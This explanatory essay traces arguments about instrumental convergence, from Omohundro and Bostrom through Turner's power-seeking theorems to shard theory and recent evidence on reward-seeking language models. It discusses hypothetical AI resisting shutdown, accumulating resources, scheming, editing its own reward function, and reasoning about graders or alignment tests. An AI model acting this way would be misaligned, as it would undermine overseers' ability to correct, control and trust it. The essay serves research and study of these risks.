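# Shard theory and the utility-maximizer case for instrumental convergence

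## The utility-maximizer argument and Turner's theorems, 2008 to 2021

Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate means useful. Someone trying to cure a disease and someone trying to corner the market in tin would both benefit from money, time and good health, and neither needs to value those things for their own sake. For AI, the claim is that systems built for different purposes would tend to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave them either goal. Much of the worry about advanced AI escaping human control rests on this claim.

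The classic case for instrumental convergence models an agent as a maximizer of one fixed quantity. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, according to which training instead produces many values, each active only in some contexts. This was a surprising position for Turner, who had spent the preceding years proving the best-known theorems on the classic side. How shard theory affects the classic argument depends on that argument's assumptions, some of which are easy to miss.

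### Utility, reward and policies

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To get an action's expected utility, multiply the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add the results. A utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function. Economists use this as an idealization, and no real person behaves this way for long.

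A reward function is different from a utility function, although the two often look alike on paper. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each state or action. During training, that number determines how the learning algorithm updates the system. In Turner's theorems, however, the reward function serves as a utility function, which the agent maximizes. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between these two roles.

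The theorems model the world as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions and transitions. What comes next depends only on the current state and action. The video game Pac-Man is close to an MDP, with the screen as the state, because it makes no difference how the player got there. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, and an optimal policy earns the most total reward possible. Future rewards are included in that total but shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 takes the agent from looking barely one step ahead to weighing the distant future almost as much as the present.

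### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro (2007) gave the argument its first influential form in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example was a chess-playing robot.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) begins his argument for the drives with self-improvement. He argues that a system that can alter its own software has a strong reason to do so, since it would benefit from a better algorithm for the rest of its existence. But a careless alteration might change its goals, and the system would then work against its present aims for just as long. It therefore has reason to clarify those aims and write them explicitly as a utility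 function.

Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to explain why a machine would have a utility function rather than a looser set of aims. An agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. In markets and natural selection, such patterns put an agent at a disadvantage only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A machine that inspects its own design, however, could look for every possible weakness and remove it in advance, provided the repair does not take too many resources. On this account, the machine would end up as a rational economic agent.

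The drives then follow quickly. An unplugged robot cannot win any more games of chess, so the robot acts to prevent the unplugging. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), added that the robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also play better with more computing power and more money for chess tutors, and its utility function gives it no reason not to rob a bank to pay for them. Omohundro did allow exceptions in which a system might change its own utility function, for instance to remove a part that takes too many resources to store, or to add a preference for retaliation in order to deter attackers.

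### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of the argument that relied on less formal theory and split it into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so a very capable system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves open whether such a goal would be foolish or immoral in some richer sense.

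According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because achieving them raises the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

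Bostrom argued that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep using resources. His example was an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent continues as long as no other action has higher expected utility. The example works because the agent is a strict maximizer that cares about nothing else. If it had a second interest, or a habit of stopping when the job seemed done, the conclusion would not automatically follow.

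Bostrom qualified his claims more than many readers remember. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't do it easily, or for one whose rivals have already taken everything. He also doubted part of Omohundro's route to rationality. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a bookmaker, but one that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping those beliefs and avoids the effort of correcting them. This matters because the pressure to become coherent was Omohundro's reason for expecting a utility maximizer.

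### The case in four premises

Put together, the argument that an AI produced by training would seek power (that is, act to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different goals) comes to this:

1. A trained agent pursues one coherent goal.
2. That goal could be almost anything.
3. Most goals are better served by having power.
4. A capable agent sees this and acts on it.

Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would have a coherent goal, because self-improvement would push it toward one and incoherent preferences would leave it open to exploitation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supports the claim that this goal could be almost anything, but only as a claim about what is possible. He noted that the thesis does not establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. It also does not address which goals a given training process tends to produce. Bostrom expected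 capable agents to act on the usefulness of power because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons that apply to it.

The "most goals" part of the argument rested on examples for years. *AI prediction case study 5*, which analyzes Omohundro's paper as a forecast, separates a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weak claim. An example such as a chess robot that fights its operators shows that this behavior is possible, but is poor evidence of how often it would occur.

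### What Turner set out to prove

Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, tried to quantify what others had argued from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked for what share of reward functions the optimal policy seeks power. They revised the paper heavily before it appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad includes it in a small group of "power-seeking theorems" that try to state Omohundro and Bostrom's idea formally.

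The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that machines never had to evolve and so lack the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Turner and colleagues replied that instinct is irrelevant. If most objectives in a given environment are best served by staying alive, an optimal agent will usually stay alive, however it came to exist.

The theorems address the premise that most goals are better served by power. The paper assumes the other premises. It models an agent that follows an optimal policy for one reward function, so the agent already has a single coherent goal and acts on every advantage open to it. The paper also counts over a collection of reward functions rather than offering a theory of which goals training produces.

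### Measuring power

Power, in the everyday sense the paper starts from, is the ability to achieve goals in general. Money is power because it helps with so many different projects, and a deactivated machine has none. To turn this into a number, Turner and colleagues took the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. They wrote the result in capitals to keep it apart from the ordinary word:

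POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R collects starting from state s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so that reward does not reflect its control over the future. The discount weights on all future steps add up to γ / (1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

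An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition is purely comparative and sets no threshold above which an agent counts as a power-seeker.

Turner used a toy world to illustrate this. An agent begins at a start state, where it can take candy or wait. If it takes the candy, it stays there forever. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug, and stays with that choice forever. Each of the five states (start, candy, wait, chocolate, hug) gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so nothing in the set-up favours hugs over candy.

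The only mathematics required is the average value of the best of several random draws. The chance that n independent uniform draws all fall below x is x^n, and from this it follows that the largest of them averages n / (n + 1). At candy the agent has no choice left, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. At wait it can pick the better of two, which gives 2/3. At the start, with γ near 1, almost all of the reward comes from wherever the agent finally settles, and it has three places to choose from, so POWER is about 3/4. (The exact value at the start is 2/3 + γ²/12. A short-sighted agent gets less out of the same options because it discounts the choice that comes later.)

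So waiting seeks power relative to taking the candy. Whether waiting is also optimal depends on the reward function. When γ is close to 1, the agent should go wherever the largest of the three final rewards lies. Two of the three places can be reached only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for about two thirds of reward functions. When γ is close to 0, the agent chooses between the immediate rewards of candy and of waiting, and the share falls to about one half. In between, the share is 1/2 + γ/6.

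The result concerns which option optimal agents tend to take when they face a choice. It doesn't imply that they hold on to power, and they eventually give it up. In this example, the agent's POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3 even when it waits, and then to 1/2 when it finally picks the chocolate.

### Orbits, and what "most" means

The two-thirds figure depends on drawing every state's reward independently from the same distribution, which is nothing like how rewards work in real tasks. Early versions of the paper relied on this assumption, but the 2021 version used a symmetry argument to remove it.

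The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by every way of swapping which states get which rewards. Suppose that in the toy world candy is worth 1 and every other state 0, and that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward (γ = 1). The orbit then has five members, one for each state that could have the reward of 1. Taking the candy is best if candy has it, and waiting is best if chocolate or the hug does. If the start state or the wait state has it, the agent only passes through that state, so both moves give a long-run average of zero. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote, and here waiting wins two to one, with two abstentions.

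The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose the options on the right of a fork include a copy of those on the left, meaning that some relabelling of states maps the left-hand options onto some of the right-hand ones. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, swapping its rewards according to the relabelling produces one that makes going right strictly better. Two different functions never turn into the same one, so in every orbit at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. If the right-hand side also offers something useful that the copy does not cover, then in at least some orbits strictly more functions favour right.

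This gives "most reward functions" an exact meaning. Most reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. The standard is demanding because it must hold in every orbit, although a tie within an orbit is enough to meet it.

The result is also a count rather than a probability. Every member of an orbit counts equally, including rearrangements that no engineer would specify. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some members of an orbit likelier than others in practice. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids rewarding power in harmful ways. That suspicion is reasonable, but the theorem does not establish it.

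### From candy to shutdown

The paper applies the orbit argument in two main ways. One version holds at every discount rate but requires the two sides of the fork to match exactly, including what happens along the way, and few environments meet that requirement. The other considers only long-run average reward, which depends on the state or repeating cycle where the agent settles permanently, not on how it gets there. Average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set of such states and cycles.

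Shutdown fits this second version well. If we model it as a terminal state, one that the agent can enter but never leave, it is just one of many states where the agent can stay. If we relabel candy as "off" in the toy world, being off is the best final state for a third of reward functions under the original uniform draws. Each additional state where the agent can stay lowers that share. In a grid of eleven states, any of which the agent can stay in, a particular state is best for one in eleven reward functions.

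The paper notes that its corollary shows only that agents tend not to stay in any given state, not that they avoid passing through it. A robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there. But nothing leaves a terminal state, so an agent can avoid staying in one only by not entering it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the ghosts and maze stay the same but the score is replaced by another reward function. For most of the possible replacements, it is still optimal not to die immediately.

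The discussion section goes much further. It argues that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could, and it conjectures that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The authors had no formal account of when POWER-seeking takes power from other agents.

### Limits within the mathematics

The theorems give sufficient conditions for power-seeking to tend to be optimal. They don't apply without the required symmetry, and irregular randomness in an environment is enough to break it. Power-seeking is also not part of the definition of an optimal policy, and Turner and colleagues constructed cases where optimal policies don't seek power.

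In one of these counterexamples, from an earlier version of the paper, going up leads to a state where the agent stays forever, while going right leads down a short corridor to a choice between two final states. The right-hand path has more power by any sensible measure. But the agent is very short-sighted (γ = 0.12), and high rewards are more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x²). The paper reports that about 91% of reward functions then favour going up, even though that leaves the agent fewer options. That figure looks like a mistake. At this discount rate, 88% of the weight on the right-hand path falls on its first state, so the agent is very nearly comparing two rewards drawn from the same distribution. The calculation gives about 51%, which is still a majority and therefore enough for a counterexample.

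The final version has a clearer example, in which an agent chooses between two roads. One road keeps three places to settle within reach and has a POWER of 3/4. The other keeps only two of those three within reach and has a POWER of 2/3. The road with less POWER is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the other road is a detour whenever the best place is one of the shared pair. Having more options raises the agent's average attainable reward across goals, and this can happen even when the agent would do better elsewhere under most of those goals.

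The answer also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If each state includes a complete log of the agent's past actions, the same environment becomes an endlessly branching tree in which every state leads to equally many futures. With independent rewards, all states then have equal POWER and the effect disappears. A defender can fairly reply that hardly anyone's goals are about arbitrary action logs, but this reply relies on a claim about which goals are realistic, and the theorems were meant to work without such a claim.

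The model is also idealized. The environment is finite and the agent sees all of it, whereas in most real tasks an agent sees only part of its environment. The most important idealization is that the agent is optimal. The authors concede that learned policies rarely are, even superhuman ones, and state that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They expected the main conclusions to carry over to imperfect agents, and Turner published an extension toward such agents in 2022, before his doubts about the whole approach grew stronger.

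## Shard theory and the premises it rejects, 2022 to 2023

Turner's theorems start with an agent that already has a reward function to maximize. Shard theory is an account of where an agent's values come from, and it holds that training does not normally produce an agent with a reward function to maximize. Quintin Pope, a PhD student at Oregon State University, and Turner set out the theory in September 2022 in "The shard theory of human values", the central post of *Shard Theory* (2022), a series they wrote with colleagues. The theory is primarily about people.

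### The baby and the juice pouch

The main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. Early on, the baby's movements are little more than reflexes, and one of them happens to bring the juice to its mouth. The taste of sugar sets off hard-wired reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens whatever computations had just led to the reward. The baby first learns something crude, like "if a pouch is in front of my face, grab it".

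Meanwhile the baby is building a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that it uses to predict what it will sense next. Once that model includes a concept of a juice pouch, reward can strengthen decisions that use the concept as well as reactions to seeing a pouch. The baby can now turn around for a pouch behind its back, or crawl to where it last saw one. Pope and Turner call these influences together a juice shard. In general, a shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active in contexts similar to those where reward strengthened it.

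Later the child can compare plans. The world model predicts where each plan leads, and every active shard adds some weight for or against that plan, which Pope and Turner call a bid. The juice shard bids for plans that the child expects to end in drinking juice. It does not bid for plans that end with the sugar-reward circuitry firing, because the reward strengthened thoughts about juice, and the baby did not know it had such circuitry.

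Shard theory holds that social values form in the same way. CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner had become a postdoc, summarised the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In its example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

### From brains to trained networks

Shard theory assumes that the genome leaves most of the cortex without ready-made knowledge or preferences, that the brain learns by predicting its own sensory input, and that it also does reinforcement learning, with simple hard-wired circuits supplying the reward. Pope defended all three assumptions on AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, but denied that they imply people are blank slates. Genes can still shape values by setting what the reward circuits respond to.

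One experiment that Pope discussed there is hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the rats were then injected with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, they went straight to the sprayer, although it had always been unpleasant before. Pope's explanation is that the genome sets up predictors of certain sensations, such as salt in the mouth, and can use what they have learned to make the sprayer attractive when the body needs salt. That may well be right, but it means some wants can guide behavior before any reward has strengthened them.

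Applying the theory to AI requires a further argument. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?*, a later examination of the theory's claims about the brain, suggests that the same might apply to AI because developers often train it with reinforcement learning too. Pope had more specific evidence. Researchers can predict recorded activity in the brain's language areas from a language model's internal activations, and they do so much better with a trained model than with a randomly initialized one. But two systems could represent a sentence in similar ways and still have quite different values. They also learn in a different order, since a child likes juice years before hearing about reward circuitry, whereas a language model is trained on plenty of text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins.

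### Reward as reinforcement

Turner had already made the argument about reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* in July 2022. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. A reward optimizer would rather have the button pressed than put the trash away. Turner argued that training probably won't produce such a robot, because the computations that led to the button press were about trash.

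The update rule of REINFORCE, an early algorithm of the kind Turner had in mind, makes this easier to see:

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the total reward that followed the action, and α is a small step size. Reward therefore determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. The network takes in a state and puts out an action, and it needn't represent reward at all. On average these updates push the policy toward more reward, but the finished network doesn't necessarily choose actions by predicting how much reward they will bring.

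Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He argued that it selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward. He also rejected the argument from textbook proofs that reinforcement learning converges on an optimal policy. Those proofs assume that the algorithm passes value back from every state, however remote. On that assumption, a person would inevitably cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action would soon die.

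Turner's case against wireheading, in which an agent seizes its own reward signal, relies on instrumental convergence. A robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing its reward button would teach it to care about the button instead, and the trash would not get put away. It therefore leaves the button alone, and Turner wrote that the same reasoning holds for most goals. Pope remarked in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values, and called this convergent power-seeking. Even in 2022, neither of them treated instrumental convergence as refuted.

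People are a difficult case for the argument. Turner conceded that most people, unless very hungry, would probably rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

### Algorithms that plan toward reward

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addressed model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't learn to predict the consequences of actions. He had accepted from the start that AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, maximizes reward.

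Model-based methods are the harder case for Turner's essay. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) describes them as planning through imagined sequences of events with predicted rewards. Critics of the essay pointed to one such algorithm, DreamerV3, as a step toward utility maximization that also achieved leading results. DreamerV3 is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its finished policy acts without searching through futures. DreamerV3 trains the policy on imagined futures scored by predicted rewards, which shape the network much as real reward does in REINFORCE.

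An agent that searches at the moment of decision and takes the action with the highest predicted reward is an exception. Turner agrees, provided that the search contributes most of the agent's skill. The argument then moved to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines search with a learned estimate of how good each position is. Turner held that the estimate contributes most of the skill, and that it might track something that merely correlated with winning. His opponents replied that deeper search corrects the estimate, and that such programs will sacrifice territory when ahead if doing so makes the win safer. The opponents' argument is stronger for board games, where the program knows the rules and can tell who won. In less well-defined environments, a planner usually has to predict the reward as well, and Lee and colleagues found that this prediction is often the bottleneck.

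### Whether language models seek reward

Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model already has a concept of reward, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, although he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

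Many models cheat, but that doesn't settle whether they seek reward itself. A coding model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to score well, but it may have done so out of something like habit. Direct tampering with the reward would be stronger evidence. In a 2024 Anthropic experiment, a model trained on a series of tasks that invited cheating went on to edit its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

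Newer evidence fits Turner's original position less well. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models that reason about how a task will be graded or overseen. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, this reasoning was so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers had trouble telling whether a model believed it was in training. According to a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the reasoning became more frequent during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The models sometimes reasoned incorrectly. For example, a model could recognize an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it would earn reward by following every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

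A model can think about the grader without valuing its approval, and its reasoning can be so convoluted that it supports nearly any interpretation. In the 2026 debate over *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus seemed to be obeying an overpowering urge rather than pursuing a goal such as pleasing the user or fooling a judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the grader's judgments directly instead of the behavior its designers intended. The paper's method is to instil contrasting beliefs in a model, which is a better test than reading the model's stated reasons. If the model's behavior follows a changed belief about what the grader favors, habit alone is a poor explanation.

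It is no longer reasonable to treat reward-seeking as a remote possibility for language models, but what kind they might have is still an open question. A tendency to work out what the grader will reward would itself be a shard if it were active only when a task looks like a test. A model that pursued reward in every context would be much closer to the utility-maximizing agent in the classic argument.

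### What happens to the four premises

Shard theory rejects the premise that a trained agent pursues one coherent goal, because the choices of an agent made of shards may not fit any single utility function.

Shard theory also rejects the premise that the goal could be almost anything, at least as a guide to what training produces. On AXRP, Pope recalled the example that shard theory couldn't explain people being generally anxious around tall sunflowers, because no hard-wired reward relates to sunflowers. On this view, values have to trace back to an agent's history of reinforcement, so treating them as random draws from the space of reward functions would be a mistake. This is compatible with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, though Pope was sceptical of that thesis on other grounds. Values that trace back to reinforcement also need not be good. Pope said that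 shard theory can't rule out evil, since some humans are evil and the theory is supposed to describe humans.

Shard theory leaves in place the premise that power helps achieve most goals, because that premise is a claim about goals. The count of reward functions in Turner's theorems is also still correct, but shard theory rejects the assumption that connects this count to behavior.

Turner's candy example can illustrate this, although neither he nor Pope used it this way. Suppose training has repeatedly rewarded an agent for eating candy it could see. From the start, the agent can see the candy but not the chocolate or the hug, which are beyond the waiting state. Only its candy shard is active, so it takes the candy. A far-sighted optimal agent would still do better to wait under two thirds of reward functions, but this agent isn't maximizing any of them. If somebody hid the candy and a shard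 for hugs became active, the agent might wait. How often it waits depends on its training and on what it can see.

The example is deliberately easy because it gives the agent one simple shard and no foresight. An agent that has many shards and can plan far ahead is a harder case.

### Expected utility and "strong coherence"

Omohundro had expected self-improvement to turn a loose set of aims into a utility function. Filan raised a similar idea with Pope, asking why the whole system wouldn't end up very close to an expected utility maximizer if shards combine in complicated ways and learn not to waste resources.

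Pope said he used to believe this, and had pictured the shards making every beneficial trade and insurance contract with one another. He gave up the idea mainly because of the computation it would require. To weight the shards properly, an agent would have to predict all the contexts it will be in and which shards each one activates, and the number of possibilities probably grows exponentially.

He also thought that expected utility describes people badly. Someone on a diet may hide the Oreos from themselves. A person with one fixed value for Oreos and another for fitness would weigh the two and gain nothing by making the Oreos harder to see. Hiding them makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates an otherwise inactive shard, and shards active at calmer moments bid to keep it inactive. One could still write down a utility function that fits this behavior, but Pope objects that one can do the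 same for a brick. For a neural network, researchers can sometimes construct an "energy function" whose minimum reproduces the network's output exactly, but it is no more informative about the network's preferences than the raw weights are.

The argument that removing inconsistencies takes resources works well against perfect coherence. It is weaker against partial coherence, because an agent could fix the inconsistencies that harm it most and leave the rest.

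The pseudonymous writer DragonGod explicitly applied this line of thought to instrumental convergence in *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), using "strong coherence" to mean behaving roughly like a utility maximizer. DragonGod argued that humans and other animals aren't strongly coherent, that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are, and that such a design may be "anti-natural" for intelligence in our universe. If so, instrumental convergence would need rethinking, since it might still appear in less coherent systems but perhaps in very different forms. DragonGod labelled all this low-confidence speculation.

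Part of the evidence came from evolution. Fear, play and friendship helped mammals to reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake. This counts against the picture of an agent that has one fixed final goal and treats everything else as a means to it. The evidence is less reassuring about power, because the same process could make an agent value resources or survival for their own sake if they were useful often enough in training.

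The strongest objection in the comments was that an agent with changeable values could build a strict maximizer without changing itself, for instance by wrapping a capable mind in a loop that scores plans. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design such a system, since people can only obtain sophisticated AI through search processes such as training. That reply addresses what people can do now, but it gives little reason to think that much more capable systems couldn't do it later.

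### A network in a maze

The best early evidence for values that depend on context comes from a small network that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, studied about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the corner and the cheese. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: the distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the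 network would reach the cheese.

That is a modest improvement, and it doesn't by itself favour shards. An agent with a single utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, would also go for the cheese when it was close. But that agent would care about the number of steps, and cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after they controlled for steps. This looks more like a response to seeing the cheese nearby, as with the Oreo, than a calculation about the route.

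They then found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze) tracked the location of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a high value often sent the network toward the corresponding part of the maze.

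The edits gave only partial control. The network sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit. The team concluded that it had not found all the cheese-seeking mechanisms. Pope read the study as support for shard theory, with one influence pulling the network toward nearby cheese and another pulling it toward the upper right. The results fit that reading, but the network has only 3.5 million parameters and only navigates mazes, so the study can't show whether a system that makes long-term plans would stay divided between competing influences.

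### What counts as a shard

The maze study found channels that track cheese, but it didn't establish where a cheese shard begins or ends, and the theory offers no test for this. Early readers asked for a mathematical definition of a shard. They wanted to know how many neurons make up a shard, whether that number changes, and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Some also complained that most of the theory's true claims were already in older work on predictive processing and on the mind as a collection of agents.

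*Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) describes the theory's aim as explaining how an agent's reinforcement schedule systematically relates to the values it learns. With a finished theory, one could predict an agent's values from its training history. Pope acknowledged on AXRP that most of the theory's successes so far were explanations of things people already knew about humans. When Filan asked whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope declined to answer because he had no evidence favoring one picture over another.

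That was an honest answer, but it leaves the two sides of the argument hard to compare. Anyone can calculate the POWER of a state in Turner's toy world and dispute the assumptions behind the number. Shard theory makes more realistic assumptions about training, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how often an agent made of shards would choose to wait.

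## Turner's reservations and what remains of the theorems, 2020 to 2026

The numbers from Turner's toy world are useful only to the extent that its model of an agent is accurate. The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized that model in an online exchange with Turner in 2020, two years before shard theory appeared, arguing that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He said the optimal policy for a human, judged by reproduction, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. He argued that we can't learn how actual people behave by studying that ideal.

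Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy, so it makes sense to know how an agent would behave at that limit. Ngo answered that almost none of these proofs hold once a neural network is involved, which Turner had half admitted in a footnote. (By 2022 Turner was himself rejecting the argument from convergence proofs.)

Turner then compared the theorems to the physicist's spherical cow, arguing that someone who starts with a simplified model and then asks which differences from reality matter will get further than someone who refuses to simplify. Ngo replied that this particular model had given the cow infinite weight, so it seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill but really predicted that it would swallow the hill. Ngo saw an optimal policy as a cheat sheet for every possible situation rather than an extreme degree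 of skill, and thought it resembled skill only in very simple cases. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft but was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

Turner's best defence didn't depend on optimality. People can see, without computing an optimal policy, that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, and an agent smarter than people would presumably see it too.

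Ngo also objected that the goals agents learn may be distributed very differently from the space of reward functions, and this is the objection that lasted. If training is good at producing rule-followers and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes, agents trained on almost any reward function would do well without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this mattered. The defence he had just given doesn't answer it, because an agent can understand that staying switched on would serve most goals without choosing its actions on that basis.

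Turner later added a note to the exchange, writing that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful". He kept one claim about the theorems, that they have interesting implications for agents that plan by applying their own utility function to an internal model of the world.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner's public doubts began in 2022, in a retrospective on his PhD. He listed the theorems among the achievements he was proud of, but wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking much earlier and had continued partly because proving theorems with clear boundaries was comfortable. A DeepMind researcher objected that the work could help people design systems with limited incentives to seek power, and that a formal paper persuaded machine-learning researchers in a way that Omohundro's essay did not. Turner asked the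 researcher to imagine a future historian writing that alignment might never have been solved without his theorems, a claim Turner found implausible.

Turner's next reservation was about reward. On 16 May 2023 he added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal guide to the first version of the theorems. He called the guide "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Because it treats the reward function as a trained agent's goal, he expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed his essay on why reward is not the optimization target.

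In March 2024, Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticized the "counting argument" for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. According to this argument, many different goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few specific ones would make it behave well honestly, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner borrowed a reply from a draft by other critics of the argument, which considers a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and nearly every function that fits the 992 examples gives nonsense on the rest. (One picked at random would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right.) If counting were a good guide, the network would fail on new problems, but it generalizes to them. In a footnote, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting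 arguments", having written two papers of them.

The best answer to this is a long critical comment on the essay, which argues that deep learning generalizes well on addition because researchers spent decades selecting methods that do. Nobody has a comparable record of selecting methods that carry good behavior over to much more capable systems. When a network fails to generalize, people add data until it succeeds, which doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. On this view, counting describes what someone should expect when they know little about how training works. This is fair, but it makes the count a starting guess, which evidence about real training should quickly outweigh. Other commenters added that the argument's main proponents never meant to count functions.

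The essay's argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter described training a model with long internal reasoning and heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes, Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, since developers who train for agency may get it. This exception has since become more important, because developers now train models by reinforcement learning over long chains of reasoning.

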